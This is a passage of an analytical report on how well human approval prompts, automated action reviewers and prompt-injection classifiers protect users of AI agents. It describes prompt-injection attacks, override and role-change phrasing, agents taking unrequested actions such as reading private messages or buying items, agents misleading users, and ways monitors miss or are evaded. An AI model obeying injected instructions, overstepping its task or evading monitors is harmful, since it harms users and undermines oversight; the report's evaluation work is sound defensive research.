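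The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
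| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. Asking a person about every command would therefore have added only 0.6 percentage points to auto mode's catch rate. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only six of the 116 (5.2%) that it allowed. Commands that get past the classifier seem to be hard for people to catch too, which makes a person answering the same prompts a poor backup.

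The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways. Fatigue also can't fully explain the low block rates, because the testers let through about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

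The testers in this experiment were judging coding commands and had no files or money of their own at stake, so the 13.6% may not apply to someone approving a hotel booking. A different setting would still have to change the results enormously to close a gap of 75 percentage points. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. It reported no false-alarm rate for the testers or for auto mode in these sessions.

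### An assistant that does more than the user asked

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment from the same month that is closer to everyday use. In it, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

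One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest. Each person in the third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Model-assisted review | User's own rules |
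|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Participants who were asked to approve each action also allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they were not refusing everything. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

In model-assisted review, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, along with three necessary ones. Participants then approved 46% of the unrequested actions, so the result is less a failure of the model than it appears. When an automated reviewer refers every doubtful case to a person, that person's errors still affect the outcome.

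After statistical adjustment, the standing rules did about 20 percentage points worse than asking for approval of every action. Their difference from model-assisted review was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that their "ask" rules covered. Only 15 other unrequested actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

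Only 10 of the 35 participants chose a "never" rule for private information, though it would have blocked two unrequested actions without stopping anything useful. Participants couldn't know this in advance, and "ask" may have seemed the careful choice. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a permission system works.

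Yan can't explain why the group with rules approved more of the actions it was shown. The comparison also leaves out actions that "never" rules had already blocked, and the people who wrote those rules might have refused these actions anyway. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, which weakened the randomisation, but the result was similar among the original participants.

Some approvals were probably deliberate. Of the 34 participants who judged every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but which was harmless and arguably helpful. Excluding that action raises the group's blocking rate from 60% to 68%. The experiment therefore measures what people will tolerate as well as what they notice. Few people would knowingly let someone steal their card details, so they might block an attack like that more often if the prompt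 made it visible.

### Why the results may differ

The two experiments differ in many ways, so any explanation for their different results is an interpretation. One likely reason is that problems were more frequent in Yan's experiment. In its simulated day, 39% of the actions were unrequested, so participants had frequent reminders to read carefully. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could contain more than 50 harmless prompts. Yan's participants had also judged examples of spending, publishing, deleting and data access beforehand, which may have put them on alert.

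Yan's prompts were also easier to understand than a coding agent's. They described each action in ordinary language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, and most people have an opinion about something like a stranger reading their messages. A coding agent's prompt may contain a long command whose effect even a programmer would find hard to work out.

Session length may also matter. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts and finished the study in about 11 minutes. But Anthropic's testers caught only 17% early in their sessions, so length would not explain most of the gap.

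In a browser game, players had one minute to approve or deny a coding agent's commands, knowing that some would be dangerous. According to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the average player missed one threat in three over more than 40,000 plays. Despite the time pressure and technical commands, players caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because they were looking for threats. The comparison is rough, since players chose to play and had nothing to lose. Their performance still declined within the minute. Two thirds of players approved the most-missed command, although the malicious script it would run was shown above the prompt.

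### What people do in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if only one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice an attack in a plan.

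Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules with almost the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Developers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported, and careless approval is easy to forget or understate.

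The survey also shows that attention is selective. About 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it would not help much against a harmful action that looks routine.

Some of these habits have contributed to real damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed incidents, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent acted with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't reveal what the script will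 do. The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely publish accounts of prompts that worked.

Anthropic also compared harm in real Claude Code sessions that used manual approval with harm in those that used auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

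Users chose their mode rather than being randomly assigned one, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on riskier systems. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 sessions per mode. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Auto mode could plausibly have more harmless sessions flagged if the systems pick up attempts that it blocked. The comparison fits the experiment with testers, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

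Approval fatigue existed before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises research from the early 2010s showing that few Android users read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. People accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the wording looked familiar. How well browser warnings worked depended heavily on their design, which gave some reason to think that better prompts could help.

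### Watching an agent and checking its results

A user can also supervise without answering prompts, by watching the agent or checking the result. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the first approach using 16 kinds of manipulative web design, such as boxes already ticked against the visitor's interests. Each of its 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording, let it continue if they approved, or skip it if they disagreed.

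Participants avoided ten kinds of manipulation more often when supervising Operator, four equally often and two less often. (The paper's text reports 14 improvements, but four of these are ties at 100%.) Avoidance of harmful default settings rose from 33% to 80%, while avoidance of forced registration fell from 40% to 25%. Each percentage is based on about a dozen people or fewer. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of supervision, because Operator may have avoided some of the manipulation by itself.

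Participants did not necessarily notice more manipulation when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. They often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, which avoided some traps they had not recognised. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. In the hotel example, a user who watched this way might check the chosen hotel carefully but miss the visit to another website.

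But participants almost always examined an action when Operator asked about it, for example before placing an order. Well-timed prompts therefore look more promising than having users watch continuously, at least when prompts are rare.

Bad actions are harder to notice when the agent is misleading, because the user may have little to go on except the agent's own account. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied this with 303 people and found widespread failures to notice the deception. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and ways of checking that take little effort.

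People can also miss mistakes when they check an agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web agent that shows its plan, steps and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all from a large technology company. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

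The researchers then tried to make errors easier to find. Their final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the original display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much in a study this size. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole improvement came from rejecting fewer correct ones.

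The new display helped participants find errors faster, but when they accepted a wrong answer, it also made them more confident, with average confidence rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. In an earlier round, participants had often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A tidy explanation can therefore make users feel they have checked an answer when they haven't.

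In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence over repeated tasks. They asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and contained a defect that the tests did not reveal in the other two. The participants knew that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

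Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the required tests, but they often just reran an example or told the agent to check its own work. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

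A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That group contained just six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for confirmation prompts, because between attacks users mostly see the agent working correctly.

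Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Users of a web agent rarely get this kind of feedback, and may never find out, for example, that a form they approved leaked their phone number.

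### The case for fewer and clearer prompts

Defenders of human approval can reply that these failures happen because the prompts are bad and too frequent. A user who sees two clear questions a day might do much better than a tester clicking through 50 shell commands. Hossain and colleagues provide the best evidence for the point about clarity.

In one example, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse. Only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the problem.

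Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. The first kind of prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third also included the user's original instructions and a full log of events. The fourth contained the same information as the third, but it opened with the user's instructions and stated the combined consequence directly, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice data and would go to the auditor.

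| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Instructions and consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Better information clearly reduced the share of malicious requests that people approved, from 55.0% to 24.2%. Stating the consequence may work better than showing a full log, but this is less certain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of stating the consequence, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point benefit to a 3.8-point disadvantage. When the problem depended on several earlier steps, participants approved seven of 30 requests with each format.

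The clearest prompts took about twice as long to answer as the simplest. Half a minute is reasonable for one purchase, but 50 prompts at that speed would take almost 28 minutes. Participants also refused about one harmless request in seven. That rate is acceptable when half of all requests are malicious, but in ordinary use nearly all requests are harmless, and users would probably not keep refusing so many. A prompt can also state a problem clearly only if software has detected it. The monitoring system that Hossain and colleagues built caught 89.2% of violations in a separate test, so a prompt could not warn users about the rest.

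The evidence that fewer prompts help is weaker. In Yan's experiment, model-assisted review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but participants blocked no more of the unrequested actions. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to matter. Fatigue apparently did matter in Anthropic's experiment, but removing all of it would have raised the testers' catch rate only to about 17%. Prompts probably need to be clearer as well as fewer.

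Users can also be asked less often if they review a group of actions together. They reject Claude Code's plans at a high rate, which suggests that they engage with this kind of decision. But they review a plan before the agent carries it out, so the plan can't reveal an attack on a page the agent reads later. Zhong and colleagues propose a review at the end instead. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's file changes separate until the user accepts them, and during the task it asks only about sensitive access.

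In 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, users had to make fewer decisions than with ordinary prompts, and agents succeeded just as often. These results show that changes can be held until the user reviews them, but they don't show how reliably a person would spot a bad one in the final list. Participants in the Magentic-UI study missed nearly half of the wrong answers when they reviewed finished work.

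A web agent could use the same approach for draft emails and shopping baskets, which have no outside effect until someone sends or pays. But it couldn't withhold data from a form once it had submitted the form. Waiting until the end also lets one early mistake spoil everything after it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps for this reason, but their preference doesn't show that people catch more errors that way.

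Standing rules could also be more precise. Yan suggests that software learn from repeated answers and propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient but asking about new ones. The interface could also tell users how often an "ask" rule is likely to interrupt them. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user has cancelled it. These ideas would reduce the number of decisions, but Yan has not tested whether they improve protection.

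### A decisive test on web tasks

None of these experiments followed ordinary users for several weeks as they approved a web agent's purchases, messages and forms, with bad actions as rare as they are in practice. A decisive test would do this and randomly assign people to different kinds of approval. One group could approve every action, another could approve only consequential ones, a third could approve a plan and then a final summary, and a fourth could answer only the questions that an automated reviewer could not settle.

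The researchers would have to replace one proposed action per person with a harmful one, as Anthropic did. They couldn't rely on planting hidden instructions, because good agents now resist nearly all of them. They would also have to make sure approving the harmful action had no real effect. For example, the prompt might propose sending the user's card details to an unfamiliar website, but the software would discard them. Participants would need to agree in advance to some simulated attacks, but knowing about them should affect people less over several weeks of real errands than in a ten-minute study.

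The attack should come at a random time, early for half of each group and late for the other half. This would separate fatigue from differences between heavy and light users of the agent. The attacks should also vary in difficulty. A payment to a strange website is fairly easy to question, the wrong attachment sent to a familiar recipient is harder, and a hotel promoted by a planted review may look entirely correct in the prompt.

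For each group, the researchers would count the attacks that users stopped, the harmless actions they refused, the tasks they finished and the time they spent. An automated reviewer could judge the same actions without affecting the users' decisions, so the researchers could repeat the overlap calculation from Anthropic's experiment for web tasks.

Such a test would need about 800 people, fewer than Anthropic's vendor recruited. It would have eight groups, one for each combination of four kinds of approval and two attack times. Each group would need just under 100 people to distinguish a catch rate of 40% from one of 60% by the usual statistical standards. If users who saw only consequential actions caught most of the late attacks, there would be a strong case for clear and infrequent prompts. If they caught no more than the people who approved every action, better timing would not be enough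 to make user approval a dependable safeguard.

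## Do classifiers work when attacks are rare and changing?

If one page in 1,000 is hostile, about 93% of a page classifier's flags will be false alarms, even if it catches 98% of hostile pages and wrongly flags only 1.35% of harmless ones. This problem tends to be hard to see in published tests because attacks make up a large share of their examples.

Attackers can also change their methods. Researchers measure a classifier's catch rate on attacks they have already collected, and the classifier may miss more of the attacks that come later.

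### From base rate to precision

Let *h* be the share of pages that contain a hidden instruction, *c* the classifier's catch rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. A random page has a probability *hc* of being hostile and getting a flag, and a probability (1 − *h*)*f* of being harmless and getting one. Precision is the hostile share of all flags:

precision = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

If 100 of 100,000 pages are hostile, the classifier flags 98 of them and about 1,349 of the 99,900 harmless pages, so 6.8% of its 1,447 flags are correct. Khodayari and colleagues measured a rate of one hostile page in 124,000 on the public web. At that rate, 0.06% of flags would be correct, with about 1,700 false alarms for every attack.

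Catching every hostile page would raise the classifier's precision only from 6.8% to 6.9%, while halving its false-alarm rate would raise precision to 12.7%. For half of its flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly the base rate of hostile pages.

Security researchers have known about this effect for decades. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) traces it to Axelsson's 2000 paper on systems that detect computer break-ins.

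A classifier with low precision can still be useful. In the example, a flagged page is 68 times as likely to be hostile as a random one. A service that read 50 million pages a day would need about 6,300 full-time readers to check only the flagged pages, compared with 437,500 to check them all. That is still far too many people, so a less labor-intensive method has to handle most of the flags.

A second automated check can remove many false alarms. If one action in 1,000 were bad, then at the error rates Anthropic measured for its two-stage action reviewer, the second check would raise the share of flagged actions that are bad from about 1% to 17%. The reviewer would also miss more bad actions. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the false-alarm and catch rates on different sets of actions.

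The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. When an action reviewer mistakenly refuses an action, the agent usually needs only one more attempt. If the page classifier in the example sent its flags to the user, the user would get about 14 false alarms for every real attack and would probably learn to dismiss the flags.

### Tests on BrowseSafe++

*BrowseSafe++* reports the 98% and 1.35% figures for BrowseSafe-Guard, its small detector for hidden instructions. The researchers used 9,175 pairs of pages to test it and 16 other models that they prompted to look for attacks.

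The table below gives some of the results. Half of the test pages contain an attack, so a detector's accuracy is the average of its catch rate and the share of clean pages it passes. The catch rates are calculated from the published accuracy. The last two columns are also calculated, and show the precision if one page in 1,000 were hostile and the share of clean 50-page tasks that would get at least one false flag if errors on different pages were independent.

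| Detector and page format | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Clean tasks with a false flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | 98.0% | 1.35% | 6.8% | 49% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, accessibility tree | 91.9% | 5.77% | 1.6% | 95% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, Markdown | 93.8% | 7.40% | 1.3% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, HTML | 80.1% | 4.03% | 2.0% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra, HTML | 96.5% | 14.32% | 0.7% | over 99.9% |
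| GPT-5.5, HTML | 97.6% | 20.99% | 0.5% | over 99.9% |

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the prompted models in all three text formats, with false-alarm rates of about 14% to 15%. On HTML pages, 87% of its flags were correct in the balanced test, but fewer than 1% would be correct if only one page in 1,000 were hostile.

Most of the prompted models either missed many attacks or flagged many clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 raised relatively few false alarms but missed a fifth of the attacks on HTML pages. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 98% of those attacks but also flagged two thirds of the clean pages. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge 25% to 30% of pages. Its false-alarm rate was 6.5% to 8.8% on the pages it judged, but 20% to 24% if refusals count as flags.

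The chance of a false flag grows with the number of pages an agent opens. If a classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of clean pages, the chance of at least one false flag on *n* clean pages is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a false-alarm rate of 1.35% a page, that chance is 49% for 50 pages, and between 10% and 22% for the 7.7 to 18.4 pages that agents opened on average in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Keeping it to 5% for a 50-page task would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% a page.

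Errors on real pages are probably not independent, because pages on the same site share menus and layouts. Fewer tasks would then get a false flag, but some would get several. A 50-page task would still average about 0.7 false flags. If the software blocks every flagged page, an agent comparing hotels can usually find another page, but an agent that has to read a particular contract can't.

These error rates may not apply to ordinary browsing, because the clean pages are copies of attacked ones rather than a random sample of the web. Many ordinary pages, such as weather forecasts, may be easier to judge, while an article that quotes an attack to explain it is harder. The researchers also required Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the clean page harmless in every format and discarded pairs that repeatedly failed their checks. This probably removed some of the pages most likely to cause false alarms.

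The catch rates have a similar weakness. Most of the attacks were collected because an existing classifier or a list of known patterns had flagged them, so the test can't measure how well a detector catches attacks that those filters miss. BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage because the researchers trained it on pages they had prepared in the same way as the test pages.

Catch rates also depend on how an attack is worded. When the researchers presented the same pages as Markdown, catch rates fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks that claimed to override a preference, offered the agent a tool or tried to change its role. They fell by only four points for attacks that openly told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. Attacks revised against a particular target succeed far more often than fixed ones, so scores on a fixed collection are closer to a best case.

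### Recognising an instruction and following it anyway

On 19.7% of the attacked pages in the BrowseSafe++ tests, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the hidden instruction when asked to look for one but followed it during a task. GPT-5.5 did this on only 2.0% of the pages, although the two models had similar scores as detectors. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, both missed the instruction and followed it on 19.0% of the pages.

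In this test, another model decided whether the agent's answer or actions had followed the instruction. The researchers also ran a stricter test, on a different sample, that checked whether the attack had achieved the attacker's goal. The original attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 in only about 2% of tasks in the stricter test, so many of the cases in the first test may have been partial or harmless.

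Even so, a high detection score is not a good reason to trust a model as an agent. A flag protects the user only if the software acts on it, such as by removing the passage or stopping the action.

### Detecting hijacked sessions

A classifier can also judge a whole session after it ends, using the record of what the agent did. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 earlier evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Six of the evaluations did not test the detector on data from a second source.

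One common measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Because it always compares one attacked session with one harmless one, AUROC doesn't change as attacks become rarer.

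Researchers built several simple detectors and tested them on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic sessions. One detector, which used the names of the tools the agent called and behavioural measures such as the number of steps, had an AUROC of 0.879. With the threshold set to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77% of new attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions.

If 2% of sessions were attacked, this detector's precision would be 0.076. An analyst would get about 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and about 15 would be real. Precision would rise to 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and fall to 0.039 if they were all "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks.

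A detector that read the full text of each session had a near-perfect AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms. But it had mostly learned patterns in how the benchmark's creators had generated the data. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions and in fewer than 5% of attacked ones, a clue that would be useless outside this benchmark.

The researchers then tried the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models. All five detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. When the researchers trained the same designs on AgentDojo itself, the scores rose to between 0.74 and 0.996. The hijacked sessions were therefore recognisable, but what the detectors had learned from AgentDrift didn't help. These higher scores partly reflect shortcuts, since five fixed attack phrases appeared in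 nearly all of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones.

Smaller changes also made detectors less accurate. Hiding all the tool names raised the false-alarm rate on AgentDrift from 4.5% to 74% for a detector that used the order of tool calls. Hiding some names during training kept the rate at 7% or below. Changing a session feature that attackers can control cut one detector's catch rate from 77% to 3%, although the researchers didn't test whether the altered attacks would still have worked on an agent.

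AlignmentCheck, a monitor that was not fine-tuned on either benchmark, did much better. It is a prompt, released by Meta, that gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, but no web pages or other tool outputs. The model then judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, AlignmentCheck's AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930. It flagged 90% of hijacked sessions but also 17% of harmless ones, so if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 9.6% of those it flagged would have been hijacked.

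Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same prompt as Llama, flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones on AgentDojo, for a precision of 0.32. On AgentDrift, it flagged 31% of harmless sessions, and precision fell to 0.054. An operator would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own sessions before relying on such a monitor.

AlignmentCheck's success on AgentDojo suggests that comparing an agent's actions with the user's request is more dependable than looking for familiar signs of an attack. But the evidence is limited, because the test used only 392 harmless sessions and Meta had already evaluated the prompt on that benchmark. Attacks may also be much rarer than 2%. If one session in 10,000 were hijacked, even the best of these results would mean about 430 false alarms for every real attack.

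### Outside tests of auto mode

Two companies have tested auto mode, the safeguard that Anthropic built around its action reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions in a pilot described in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). Apollo shared its recommendations and some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository was public or private.

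Apollo Research tested the new version of the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across the shared and unshared attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The miss rate on the unshared attacks alone may be slightly higher. If it also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%.

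Improvement on unfamiliar attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch particular examples. But the attacks were artificial, and Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in real use. Neither company published the false-alarm rate after the changes, so we can't calculate the new precision.

Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. If auto mode wrongly refused 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 such actions would include at least one refusal.

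Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks that use hidden instructions. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

This result is mostly due to the models themselves. Without auto mode or other added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. Auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to stop, so the test can't show how well it would protect a model that was easier to mislead.

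To separate the two contributions, the success rate with safeguards can be written as *a* × *m*, where *a* is the success rate without safeguards and *m* is the share of those successes that the safeguards fail to prevent. In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without safeguards and 5.83% with Auto-review, OpenAI's action reviewer, so Auto-review failed to prevent about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. For the Claude models, two successes are too few to estimate *m*.

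Anthropic's browser tests in July provide a better estimate. The fall from 31.5% to 0.08% for the older Claude Opus 4.8 means that *m* was about 0.3%. Earlier safeguards did much less. In February 2026 results reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical screen, an attacker given 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. This is a harsher measure because only one attempt has to work.

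The models themselves have also become better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic says this is where Opus 5's safety as an agent improved most. The Decoder reported that in a test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

The comparison between companies is less reliable than the results for each one. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both, so it didn't test the protections built into OpenAI's or Anthropic's browser products. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

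By the rule of three, 720 independent attempts without a success are consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. The 720 attempts in this test were repeats of 72 scenarios, so they provide less information than 720 different attacks would. The attacks were also developed against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in the test. In late August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time.

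### Instructions that only context can settle

Some requests are impossible to classify from their wording alone. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent may be right to act on the email if the approval is real, but the same email is an attack if the sender invented the approval.

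The researchers base their argument on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It says that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it is shared. The researchers ask the same questions about an agent's actions. In the refund example, the important question is whether the department head really gave permission, which the email can't prove.

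One study tested classifiers on this problem with 4,200 purpose-written pairs of office emails that differed in one clause. In one pair, the first email claimed that the user's assistant had prior authorisation to send acknowledgements, while the second said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a classifier that received only the email, had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling such emails apart, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

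This is a hard test for a tool that looks for typical attack wording, and a false claim of authority is only one kind of attack. But the test supports the main point, because whether the agent should reply depends on what the user asked for. A reply is appropriate if the user told the agent to confirm receipt of contracts, but not if the user asked only for a summary.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without refusing some genuine requests. If the agent has exactly the same information in a genuine case and in an attack, it must act with the same probability *p* in both. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

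The best choice depends on how common attacks are and how much each kind of error costs. Suppose one refund request in 100 is fake, paying a fake one costs €2,000, and refusing a genuine one costs €10 in extra work. Paying every request would cost an average of €20 per request, while refusing every request would cost only €9.90, even though 99% of the refusals would be mistakes.

The proof does not show that such indistinguishable cases always exist. An agent could check the sender's identity cryptographically, look up the approval in the company's records or ask the user. Each check removes some ambiguity, but the researchers expect attackers to find claims that no available check covers.

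This argument applies less to action reviewers, because they use context that a page classifier lacks. If the user asked only for a summary of some emails, a reviewer can block the agent from sending a reply, whatever the emails contain.

Experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also suggest that context helps. When they gave agents a history of legitimate requests from the same sender, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out requests beyond its permission 7.0% of the time, down from 29.9% without it. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. In another test, GPT-5.4 sent unauthorised messages to outside contacts in 34% of scenarios, but in none when the user had explicitly required approval for them.

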